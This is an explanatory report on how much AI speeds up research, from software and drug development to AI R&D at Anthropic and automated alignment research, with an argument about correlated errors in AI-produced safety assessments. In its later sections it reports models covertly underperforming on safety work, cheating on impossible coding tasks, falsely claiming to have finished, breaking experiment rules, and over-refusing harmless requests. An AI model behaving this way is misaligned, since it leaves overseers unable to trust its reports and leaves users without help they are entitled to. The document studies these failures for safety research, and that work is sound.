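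Most attempts to increase the use of evidence have aimed at other obstacles. The William T. Grant Foundation, which funds research on the subject, says that the methods tested so far mainly give officials better access to evidence, as policy briefs do, or bring them together with researchers, as knowledge brokers do. Fewer studies have tried to change the organisation itself, for example by giving someone the job of putting successful trials into practice. The results from the 30 cities suggest that such studies should come next. A simple one would randomly assign some cities a staff member to do this job for six months after a successful trial, then count how many cities in each group kept the new letter.

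### Evidence on speed itself

These experiments varied what officials learned, how strong the evidence was or how it was presented, but not how soon they received it. Spohn and colleagues came closest by randomly varying the year of the evaluation between 1981 and 2022, which had only a small effect on recommendations. This shows that officials don't much mind old evidence, but the experiment didn't test what happens when evidence arrives after a decision, because everyone had the evidence before choosing.

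The best evidence on real decisions is observational. *Program Evaluations and Policy Spending* (Rao, 2024) compared the results of 128 evaluations of conditional cash transfers in Latin America and the Caribbean, from 2000 to 2015, with later spending on the same programmes, and found no relationship. These programmes pay poor families who meet conditions such as keeping their children in school. A statistically significant benefit, compared with no effect, was associated with about $1.65 million in extra spending, less than 1 per cent of the average annual change. The result was the same when Rao combined all the evaluations from each country, and when he looked only at randomised trials or only at studies by researchers with links to the government.

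Lack of expertise is an unlikely explanation. More than half of the finance ministers in the data had doctorates, mostly in economics, according to VoxDev's *The evidence gap on evidence use* (2026). Rao thinks they faced political obstacles instead, since cutting payments to poor families is unpopular and finding the money to increase them is hard.

The exception was the 70 evaluations that came out within four years of the period they studied, where better results went with higher spending. A significant benefit was associated with about $5.4 million more in spending, or 3 per cent of the average annual increase. This supports the value of speed, but only weakly, because the amount is small and quick studies may differ from slow ones in ways that Rao could not measure. Rao also examined around 20 subgroups. If spending were unrelated to results in every subgroup, there would still be roughly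 a 15 per cent chance that at least one would show a link this strong.

The link was strongest when the party in power during the study period was still in power at publication. This may be because a government can take credit for its own success, while its successor may prefer to start something new. If so, an evaluation has to come out before the government changes to have much influence. The four years in Rao's measure start after researchers have measured the outcome, so they consist mostly of analysis, writing and publication. AI can probably shorten analysis and writing a great deal.

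## What AI speeds up in software, drug development and AI research

Software is a good place to check whether faster work at one stage leads to more finished results, because developers leave a dated record of nearly everything they do. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) used these records from more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They measured the effect of three generations of AI tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

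Together, the three generations raised the number of commits, or saved changes to the code, by 180 per cent. But this led to only 50 per cent more projects and 30 per cent more releases, according to MIT Sloan's summary of the study. In four large app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found moderately more new apps but no increase in total use. People have limited time for apps, so a new app probably has to take most of its users from existing ones.

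Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to human work that AI has not sped up. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. In the standard economic formula, this elasticity gives

output = [½ × *A*^(−3) + ½ × *H*^(−3)]^(−1/3)

where *A* and *H* are AI and human effort relative to their starting levels. The halves are an illustrative assumption that both matter equally at first. If AI effort rises to 2.8 times its starting level and human effort stays the same, output rises by 24 per cent. With unlimited AI effort it would rise by only 26 per cent.

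### A company that doubled its pull requests

A second study seems more favourable to AI. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured in pull requests, which are proposed changes that colleagues review before they become part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

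The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so developers did not reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change did not rise. AI may not account for the whole increase, because some of it occurred among all developers at once, whether or not they used the tools. He and colleagues estimate that AI raised output to between 1.5 and 2.09 times its old level.

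The two studies are compatible because they measure different stages. A pull request comes after a commit and before a release, and He and colleagues did not measure releases or customers' use of the product. The gains shrink at each stage, from 180 per cent for commits to about 110 per cent for pull requests, 30 per cent for releases and roughly zero for use. The figures come from different groups of developers, so their exact sizes aren't comparable, but you would expect this decline if each stage limits the next.

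A steady share of reversals is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but it does not show that working code is useful to anyone. The number of reversals per developer rose by an estimated 40 per cent, though more slowly than the number of pull requests.

The company kept up partly by changing how it checked code. Pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier number, but reviewers rose to only 1.5 times theirs. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share with a person's written comment fell from 39 to 21 per cent. The share reviewed automatically rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. This removed a bottleneck if the automated reviewers are good, but if they miss subtle faults, the code may later fail or be hard to maintain. The study could not measure those later effects.

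### Rentosertib

A company cannot simply hand the later stages of drug development to software. Rentosertib is a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that progressively scars the lungs. According to its developer, Insilico Medicine (2026), AI identified the protein the drug acts on and helped design the molecule. In an early trial, patients on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98.4 millilitres more air after 12 weeks. PharmaShots' *Insilico Medicine Advances AI-Designed IPF Drug Rentosertib into P-III Trial* reports a fall of 20.3 millilitres for the comparison group.

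In September 2026, Insilico dosed the first patient in a Phase 3 trial designed to follow about 320 patients for 52 weeks. In the company's announcement of the first dose, the lead investigator expected approval to take three to four years if things went well.

Nobody can say exactly how much time AI saved in discovery, because nobody discovered the same drug without it. As a rough calculation, if discovery normally takes four of the 12 years that an average drug needs to reach the market, and AI cuts it to one, the total falls by a quarter, to nine years. Instant discovery would save only one more year. AI may also help to recruit patients or prepare the application for approval, but a trial that must follow patients for a year will still take at least that long.

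Insilico also saved time in a way that had little to do with AI. Citeline's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF* reports that the company skipped the mid-sized trial that often comes before Phase 3 and went directly to the larger Phase 3 trial in China. This brings an answer sooner, but the company started an expensive trial with less evidence that the drug works.

AI could help patients more by choosing better drugs than by choosing them faster. If better choices raised the share of drugs entering trials that reach the market from one in ten to two in ten, the same number of trials would produce twice as many treatments, though each would still take years to test. Rentosertib is a single drug without Phase 3 results, so it can't yet show whether AI improves the success rate.

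### Faster progress at Anthropic

In AI research, faster output does appear to lead to faster progress. The best evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Its staff spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 studying research at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data, including test scores for unreleased models.

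METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate covers well-specified tasks, and METR would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the evidence. The main public measurement, an index that combines scores on many standard tests, has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

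METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power a company uses to train its models, did not cause the acceleration. It tentatively estimated that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current speed-up. If the pace has doubled, AI alone would have made it about 1.8 times as fast by that estimate.

This evidence is strong partly because Anthropic did not pay METR, and METR kept control of its conclusions. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) also reports that Anthropic's own private estimate in August was just below a doubling. The result surprised people who follow the subject closely. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, for example, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The unreleased models matter because someone who looked only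 at public models could more easily mistake the acceleration for a single jump.

The size of the acceleration is much less certain than its direction. Other reasonable ways of analysing the index give between 1.1 and 2.9 times the old pace, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. Anthropic may have had an unusually slow period before October 2025, which would make the later pace look faster by comparison. Outsiders also cannot check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, giving as its reason that the information could help competitors speed up.

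AI research differs from ordinary software, perhaps partly because researchers can use additional code directly. One Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more. A company can also test a new model on thousands of tasks without first finding customers. The index measures what the models can do, so it is closer to a count of good releases than a count of downloads.

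*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR has also found no obvious obstacle that would stop the acceleration over the next year. But The Decoder reports that human code review is already the new bottleneck at Anthropic, much as it was at the company He and colleagues studied.

### Output, labour and progress

People quote figures much larger than a twofold speedup for the same company, mostly because they are measuring something else. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In informal polls in October, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work.

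Self-reports like these are unreliable, and working faster doesn't necessarily mean producing more value. In METR's (2026) survey of AI users, the median respondent reported working three times as fast, but median estimates of the increase in the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks a very large increase in research labour is plausible. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from the doubling of progress:

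1. Progress comes from more training compute and from better algorithms. If growth in compute has not sped up, algorithms have to improve more than twice as fast to double the overall pace. If the two used to contribute equally, for example, algorithms must now improve three times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three.
2. Researchers need compute for experiments as well as their own labour. If both matter equally and only labour has increased, it has to rise by the square of the speed-up in algorithms, which gives four to nine times.
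3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the pace takes still more labour. Cotra's rough final estimate is ten times.

She means that each researcher does ten days' work in a day, including the thinking and reading. Ten times as many staff would achieve less, because they would have to coordinate.

Cotra's figure doesn't independently confirm METR's, because she calculated one from the other. It also depends heavily on the starting point. If progress were only 1.4 times as fast, then under the same first two steps, with equal contributions, algorithms would have to improve 1.8 times as fast and labour would have to increase about 3.2-fold. But her reasoning shows why a tenfold increase in labour is compatible with a twofold increase in the speed of progress.

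Anthropic estimates in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The paper presents this as a measure of how much of the research AI performs. Anthropic's models rated the work, and people supervised it. If Claude did that 26 per cent instantly and had no effect on the rest, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. But Claude also helps with work that people lead, so the total effect could be much larger.

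| Evidence from Anthropic | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Code contributed per engineer | 8 times the earlier level | Output |
| Staff polls | 12 times as fast | Labour, as staff perceive it |
| Cotra's calculation | About 10 times | Labour needed to explain the progress |
| Work led by Claude | 26 per cent | Share of the work, not its speed |
| METR's assessment | About 2 times as fast | Progress on well-specified tasks |

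METR's figure is the most relevant to safety, because more capable models are what safety researchers have to keep up with.

### When faster safety research still arrives late

Suppose a safety problem appears in a new model. Researchers need six months to find a solution, and the company needs three more to adopt it. If a new model arrives every 12 months, the solution is in place three months before the next model.

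Now suppose AI makes the research four times as fast and models arrive every three months. Research then takes 1.5 months and adoption still takes three, so the solution arrives after 4.5 months. That is half the time it used to take, but it is now 1.5 months late. Three months is a realistic interval, since He and colleagues list Anthropic releases in September 2025, November 2025 and February 2026.

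In general, the solution is in time if

*R*/*s* + *A* ≤ *M*

where *R* is the original research time, *s* is how many times faster research has become, *A* is the adoption time and *M* is the time between models. The total is a sum of stages, as in the earlier health ministry example, but here the deadline moves too.

| Assumptions | Months needed | Months between models | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
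| Before AI | 9 | 12 | 3 months early |
| Research four times as fast | 4.5 | 3 | 1.5 months late |
| Instant research | 3 | 3 | Just in time |
| Research and adoption both four times as fast | 2.25 | 3 | About 3 weeks early |
| Research four times as fast, models twice as frequent | 4.5 | 6 | 1.5 months early |
| Research twice as fast, models four times as frequent | 6 | 3 | 3 months late |

The solution is late because research, adoption and new models don't all speed up by the same factor. If they did, it would still arrive before the new model, though by fewer months. With research already four times as fast, the company would only have to halve its adoption time to meet the three-month deadline. Adoption could also slow down if the same few reviewers have to check many more findings.

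Counting releases may exaggerate the problem, because models that arrive four times as often don't necessarily improve four times as fast. If the pace of progress has only doubled, as METR estimates, each quarterly model is half as big a step as the old yearly one. In the 4.5 months before the solution is in use, models then improve as much as they used to in nine. A new model comes out in that time, but the solution is no further behind the models' abilities than before. If progress were four times as fast, models would improve as much in those 4.5 months as they used to in 18.

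A late solution can also remain useful if it works on later models, because the company runs one model without it for 1.5 months and can then build it into every model that follows. The delay does the most harm if the solution works only on the model that researchers studied, or if a disaster could happen in the first 1.5 months. Researchers could avoid the delay by starting 1.5 months earlier on an unreleased version of the model, if the problem is already visible there. The company could also hold back the next model until the solution is ready.

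The example may be too optimistic in assuming that AI speeds up safety research as much as it speeds up the arrival of new models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, cautions that progress may not have accelerated as much on tasks whose answers are hard to verify as it has in mathematics and programming. Answers to many alignment questions are hard to verify, though some of the experiments so far have clear scores.

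The balance also depends on how a company uses its faster researchers and its compute. If Anthropic put a larger share of both into safety, safety research might speed up more than model development does. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between safety and capabilities, but Anthropic dropped that part of the assessment before METR reached a conclusion.

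## The case for automating alignment research and the experiments so far

Researchers proposed automating alignment research before any AI could do it. In *Alignment MVP* (2022), Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, argued that people need not solve the whole alignment problem themselves. They could build a "minimal viable product", an AI system just capable and trustworthy enough to do alignment research, and use it to align later, more powerful systems. By 2023 this was his team's plan at OpenAI, as he explained on the AXRP podcast in *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023). Leike has since moved to Anthropic, whose alignment team has tested the idea in two experiments.

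### Five premises and who defends them

The argument needs five premises:

1. A shortage of researchers' time limits progress on alignment.
2. AI can supply much more of that work.
3. The additional research will be sound.
4. Developers will use it in the models they release.
5. It will be ready before the models that need it.

Leike supports the first premise by saying that alignment teams have more promising projects than people to pursue them. His Anthropic colleagues Wen, Qiu and others agree in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), and add that working on well-defined problems takes researchers' time away from vaguer ones that need human judgement more. None of them measured the shortage, but they are probably right about their own teams.

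Leike has also argued most directly that AI can do the work. In *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026), he reports that during 2025 Claude came to write almost all of his team's research code, run standard experiments mostly by itself and do most of the reading of transcripts. In an informal poll in late 2025, managers of alignment teams at Anthropic were willing to give up 10 to 25 per cent of their staff to keep their AI tools. If the smaller teams could do the same work with the tools, the tools made each person about 11 to 33 per cent more productive. Anthropic's staff reported a far larger, twelvefold speed-up in October 2026, but the models had improved a great deal by then.

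The third premise is the most disputed. Leike thinks it is often easier to judge an idea than to come up with one, so people could pick the best of a hundred or a million AI proposals. He adds that if people can't recognise a good proposal even with AI's help, they won't adopt good proposals from other people either.

Joe Carlsmith, who now works at Anthropic but writes about this in a personal capacity, accepts the premise only under certain conditions. His *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) sorts research by how people judge it. Some tasks have a score, and anyone can see whether a method raises it. Experiments and mathematics have well-established standards. For conceptual questions, such as those in philosophy, people can only think hard and argue, and they have a poor record of reaching agreement.

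Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating the scored and experimental work, and hopes it will produce better ways to check the conceptual work. He also requires that the AI not secretly sabotage its research or withhold its best efforts. According to frmsaul's *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (2026), OpenAI has already reported that GPT-6 Astra covertly underperformed on safety research.

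Leike concedes that his team made little progress in 2025 on hard tasks without clear answers, but says that researchers have found ways to measure progress in many areas of alignment and that AI can start with those. However, frmsaul notes that an important question, whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models, is hard to turn into a score.

The fourth premise gets the least defence, although Leike gives an encouraging example. Early in 2025, many leading models misbehaved badly in tests where they acted as agents. Anthropic's team added some training data and exercises aimed at this, and from Claude Sonnet 4.5 onwards the problem almost disappeared from its tests. Sonnet 4.5 came out about four months after Sonnet 4, so Anthropic can put an alignment fix into a released model quickly, although people rather than AI devised this one.

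In 2022, Leike named timing as a main weakness of his plan. Alignment research and general AI research involve similar daily work, so an AI that could speed up one could probably speed up the other. He thought general AI research would speed up anyway. By January 2026 he was warning that there might not be much time left to work out how to align superintelligence. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues report in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) that leading companies expect AI agents to develop their own successors without human involvement by 2027 or 2028.

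Carlsmith thinks alignment research may be harder to automate than general AI research, so developers may have to slow down to give it enough time. In *AI for AI safety* (2025), he argues that if safety work does not benefit from AI labour about as much as general AI research does, disaster is likely unless the alignment problem is fairly easy or developers hold back a great deal.

### A weak teacher and a strong student

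Wen and colleagues chose a small version of a problem that people will face if AI becomes much more capable than they are. A weak teacher has to train a stronger student without passing on its own mistakes. The teacher was a small language model, and the student was a model about eight times as large. The student had to learn to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer, using only the teacher's judgements, some of which were wrong.

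The measure of success is called performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (best score − teacher's score)

The best score is what the same student gets when trained on correct answers. Suppose the teacher is right 60 per cent of the time, and a student trained on correct answers is right 80 per cent of the time. If the student reaches 75 per cent with only the weak teacher's help, it has gained 15 of the possible 20 points, so the PGR is 0.75.

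Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods, and the best reached a PGR of 0.23. They then gave the problem to nine automated alignment researchers (AARs), AI agents that propose, run and analyse alignment experiments with little human help. The AARs all ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and shared their findings and code. After five more days, they reached a PGR of 0.97, at a cost of about $18,000.

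The agents had some advantages. They worked for 800 hours in total, about seven times as long as two people working eight hours a day for a week. They could invent methods, while the people only tuned existing ones. They could also submit as many attempts for scoring as they liked, so part of the 0.97 probably came from fitting the test.

Results on other subjects are therefore more informative. Wen and colleagues took two methods that the agents had found on chat data and applied them to mathematics and coding, adjusting only the settings. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, where it still doubled the human baseline. The other scored 0.75 on mathematics but made coding worse. The best method's mathematics score shows that the agents had found something more general than a way to pass one test, though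 its lower coding score shows how much the gain can depend on the subject.

The researchers also helped the agents by giving each one a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as changing how much weight the student gives to each example. Without these starting points, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and reached just under three times the human score.

### Ten alignment failures

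The second study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), covers ten failures closer to those developers see in their own products, including deception, invented facts and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked for up to 48 hours on a small model with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour, received a score and tried again.

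The score combined three to five public tests. For each test, Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect result the method closed. They then took the geometric mean, which penalises a poor result on any one test. A method that closed 80, 80 and 10 per cent of three gaps would score 40 per cent, compared with an ordinary average of 57.

Anthropic reports in its summary that the agents closed 26 to 96 per cent of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top method also beat the original model on a test the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. The methods also mostly held up in Petri, a tool in which an AI auditor tries to provoke bad behaviour in conversation and an AI judge scores the result.

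These gains depended on using several tests at once. In a separate run, agents worked on a single test of prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in text that the model processes. Their best method closed 71 per cent of the gap on that test but only 2 per cent on a second, and it made the model worse on a third. Agents improve whatever is measured, so somebody has to choose tests that together cover the real problem.

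Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that damaged a model's other abilities, but their check could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 percentage points. The models became worse at following detailed instructions in all ten cases, by about 10 to 12 points in five of them. A company might not accept that loss in a product, even for a large gain in safety.

In both studies some agents broke the rules, and the researchers excluded those results.

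### Comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues recruited 28 people as a human baseline. They had an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety, and each had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They had up to eight hours to devise a training method, and their 30 ideas covered seven of the ten failures. For each of these seven, the agents found a method that scored higher than the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average.

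This doesn't show that the agents are better researchers. The people submitted a written idea and never saw a result, while the agents could try around 150 methods and keep the best. For three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on other abilities. If the people had seen those results, they might have fixed their methods with a little more work. Chen and colleagues do not treat the test as a direct comparison either, and suggest that agents could find promising methods for people to refine.

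The costs are easier to compare. Each agent costs about $4 an hour in model time, so running five for 48 hours costs at most $960, plus the computing power for training. A person paid the study's rate of $150 an hour could cost $1,200 for a single untested idea. If the agents' work is sound, the same money can buy much more of this kind of research than before, as the second premise requires.

More agent time may soon stop helping, though. Chen and colleagues used Petri to audit four prompt-injection methods from different points in the agents' ranking. On a scale where 10 is worst, the original model scored 8.7, a mid-ranked method scored 2.5, and the top-ranked method scored 2.1. For deception, the top-ranked method was no better than a mid-ranked one. They audited only eight methods in all, so this is tentative, but better tests may now help more than additional agents.

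People still seem to matter most before there is a score. Thirty runs that started from a human idea did about as well as 30 in which the agents chose their own direction, but people had already chosen the failures and the tests. *Aligning Autoresearch* (October 2026) studied how the tests themselves are created and found that people still played a pivotal role, particularly in coming up with ideas. Wen and colleagues expect the bottleneck in alignment research to move from proposing and testing ideas to designing good evaluations. If it does, the first premise will need revising, because the shortage will be of people who can design evaluations.

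### From experimental models to Claude

Small models are cheap to experiment on, but a method makes AI products safer only if it works on a production model, one that a company trains for release. Wen and colleagues tried one of their agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's training systems. The score rose by 0.5 points, which could easily be chance.

Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but according to the full report, it had reached a PGR of 0.78 on the small models, while the best method had reached 0.97. The method that did so well on mathematics may therefore never have been tested on a production model.

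The method that failed uses the strong model's own preferences to correct the teacher's mistakes. On Anthropic's data, the model's preferences between two answers were too weak to correct much. Wen and colleagues suspect the preferences were weak because they made the model choose A or B immediately instead of letting it reason first. They also think agents tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they work on, so a method can fail when those features are missing. One attempt with one method is too little to show how often such methods will transfer.

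Chen and colleagues avoided the transfer problem by letting the AI work directly on a large model. They gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 could only create training data, not new training methods. It tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used about 2,400 examples and closed 65 per cent of the gap to a perfect Petri score across the ten failures, compared with 72 per cent for the released Opus 4.8.

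This is much stronger evidence of practical value than the trial on Sonnet 4. It shows that AI can do a large part of the alignment work that these audits measure, on a model that a company was preparing for release, in less than three days. It also suggests that repeating the search on each new model could get around poor transfer.

However, the comparison with the released model gives the AI an unfair advantage. Sonnet 5 worked to improve the same kind of score that Chen and colleagues reported, while Anthropic's training also had to address problems outside the ten, such as political bias. The AI also had an easier task than the one Leike has in mind. Sonnet 5 scored 156 on a general index of capabilities and Opus 4.8 scored 158, so the experiment did not test whether AI can align a successor far more capable than itself.

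Repeating the search on every large model would also take a lot of computing power. In another part of the study, Chen and colleagues ran 12 agents for a week on each of two open models with 32 and 72 billion parameters, with eight high-end processors for each agent. The best acceptable methods closed about 22 per cent of the combined gap on the smaller model and 39 per cent on the larger one.

On the smaller model, the agents also found a method that closed 48 per cent of the gap, but it made the model refuse too many harmless requests. Of the 73 methods the checks rejected on that model, 69 had this fault. A company that looked only at safety scores would have picked a model that many customers would find annoying. Developers will adopt what agents find only if the agents are scored on what developers want from a product as well as on safety.

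Several things that matter for a released model remain untested. Chen and colleagues did not check whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning, in which a model learns other tasks by trial and error. If they do not, a company would have to repeat the alignment work afterwards. The study also could not cover failures too new or too rare for anyone to have built a test for them.

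Some failures may appear only when a model works by itself for days. An agent that needs half an hour to train a model can try dozens of methods in a weekend, but only one if each test takes two days. Chen and colleagues warn that alignment may then improve more slowly than capabilities, because feedback on capabilities is easier to get. So the fifth premise could fail for the problems that matter most in more capable agents, even if AI handles today's well-measured failures in hours.

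Neither team reports that a released model uses a method its agents found. In August 2026 Anthropic said automated alignment training could become practical in the near term, which suggests it was not yet routine. The company may have adopted such a method since then without announcing it.

The form of a finding will probably affect how easily a company can adopt it. Wen and colleagues note that a method used in production must also run efficiently on the company's hardware and fit its existing systems. A file of 2,400 training examples should meet those conditions more easily than a new training procedure, because Anthropic already trains every model on data of this kind. The US cities readily reworded their existing letters but seldom kept new ones. By analogy, AARs may have more influence on released models if they look for better training data first, even where a new procedure would score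 higher.

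## Checking and combining research that AI produces

Chen and colleagues could tell which of their agents' methods worked because they had scored tests for every failure. A company about to release a model has to judge whether the research on it as a whole shows that it is safe. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that automated research could give a confident and badly wrong answer to this question, even if no AI is trying to mislead anyone. They work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI.

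### How a safety assessment can be confident and wrong

Bowkis and colleagues consider a plan much like Leike's. AI agents help people study the next, more capable model, and the work ends in a safety assessment. Here that means an estimate of the probability that the new model is not scheming, or secretly pursuing a goal of its own. If the risk looks low, the company deploys the model, which then helps to assess its successor. The argument against relying on this plan has five steps:

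1. Nobody can directly measure whether a very capable model is aligned. That would mean giving it the chance to do serious harm and watching what it did.
2. Researchers therefore use proxies, such as honesty tests, signals from inside the model, or the effect of a technique on a weaker model.
3. Somebody has to judge what the proxies show about the behaviour that matters. This task has no clear criteria for a right answer, and human judgement on it is systematically flawed.
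4. Agents that learn from human judgements will pick up the same flaws, and human reviewers will tend to miss the resulting errors.
5. The errors then enter the safety assessment. Even if every single result is right, the assessment will be overconfident if it treats related results as independent.

Most disagreement will probably be about the third step. Bowkis and colleagues support it with examples from the history of science, such as the widely held belief among 19th-century physicists that light travels through an "aether". Physicists eventually corrected this mistake through experiments. Alignment researchers may not get that chance, because a company could deploy a dangerous model before anyone finds the error. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* makes a similar point about feedback. Capabilities researchers can safely run a model to see whether it improved,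 but alignment researchers can't safely release a misaligned superintelligence to find out whether their method worked.

The history shows that a whole field can be wrong for decades, but not how often researchers misjudge alignment tests, and Bowkis and colleagues do not estimate this. They also accept that misbehaviour in current models is often easy to catch, so the argument is more worrying for future models than for current ones.

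Even a small error rate could matter, because the plan repeats the assessment for every new model. If each assessment has an independent 5 per cent chance of passing a dangerous model, the chance that at least one passes in ten generations is 40 per cent. With a new model every three months, ten generations take two and a half years.

### Why AI's errors may be harder to find

Human researchers misjudge proxies too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect errors in AI-written research to be harder to spot. One reason is that developers train agents to produce work that people approve of, which removes only the errors that reviewers notice.

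Suppose a batch of research contains 90 obvious errors and 10 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90 per cent of the obvious errors and 10 per cent of the subtle ones. They miss 18 of the 100. If training then removes 90 per cent of the obvious errors, 19 errors remain and reviewers miss about 10 of them. Fewer errors get through, but reviewers now miss about half of the errors instead of about a fifth, so a clean review is weaker evidence that a paper is sound. The outcome would be worse if training also taught agents to make errors look convincing.

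Agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. Agents built from the same model are likely to share errors. Agents can also produce so much research that reviewers have to hurry. Eventually, some arguments for the safety of a very advanced system may be too difficult for people to follow.

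There is already some evidence that models misreport their work. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests that used impossible coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat in 45 per cent of cases, and in 29 per cent GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished. Developers caught this behaviour because they knew the tasks were impossible.

### What a thousand correlated results are worth

Suppose *n* studies estimate the same quantity. Each has error variance σ², and the errors of any two studies have correlation *r*. The variance of their average is

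σ² × [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*] / *n*

The average of *m* independent studies has variance σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent studies that the correlated ones are worth:

*m* = *n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*]

| Correlation | Worth of 10 results | Worth of 100 | Worth of 1,000 | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | None |
| 0.05 | 6.9 | 16.8 | 19.6 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5.0 | 5 |
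| 0.4 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

If the studies' errors have a correlation of 0.2, the first ten results give as much information as 3.6 independent ones, and another 990 add only 1.4. A fifth of each study's error variance is common to all of them, and averaging reduces only the rest, so the standard error never falls below about 45 per cent of a single study's. Someone who treated 1,000 such results as independent would think their average was 14 times as precise as it is.

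Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, studied the general problem and also found that dependent sources are worth only as much as a smaller number of independent ones. The simple formula assumes equal variances and a single correlation, which real research will only roughly match. It also applies only to results on the same question, so a thousand papers on different questions can still teach people a great deal.

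The same problem affects a meta-analysis whose studies share a flaw. Suppose patients in 20 trials all know which treatment they are getting, and this exaggerates the benefit by the same amount in every trial. Pooling the trials gives a narrow confidence interval around the wrong answer, and the usual checks for disagreement between trials won't detect this bias. The early ivermectin meta-analyses likewise agreed partly because they included the same faulty trial.

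In a safety assessment, the shared flaw could be an assumption. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that all suggest a new model is not scheming, but all rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave. Suppose the chance of scheming was 20 per cent beforehand, and each paper's result is twice as likely if the model is not scheming. If the papers are independent, the chance of scheming falls to about 1 in 4,000.

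Now suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the theory is wrong, in which case the papers provide no evidence about the model. The risk is then about 1 in 50, some 80 times as high. A thousand more papers based on the same theory would barely reduce it. But one good study of the theory that cut the chance of its being wrong from 10 to 2 per cent would reduce the risk to about 1 in 240. So when AI makes research easier, it is probably better used to test shared assumptions and try unrelated methods than to produce more results of the same kind.

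### How correlated AI models are

Several teams have measured how often models make the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1 per cent of the time, compared with the roughly 0.02 per cent expected if their errors had been independent. Kohli estimates that panels of people are roughly twice as independent.

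Using different model families helps somewhat. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labels for online shopping, found an error correlation of 0.53 between models from the same family and 0.34 between models from different families. By the formula, any number of judges from one family would be worth at most 1.9 independent judges, and the limit would rise to 2.9 if every judge came from a different family. Kohli found a much smaller difference between same-family and cross-family pairs.

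Correlations can be even higher in forecasting, which is perhaps closer to judging whether a new model will be safe. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten agents running on the same model were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

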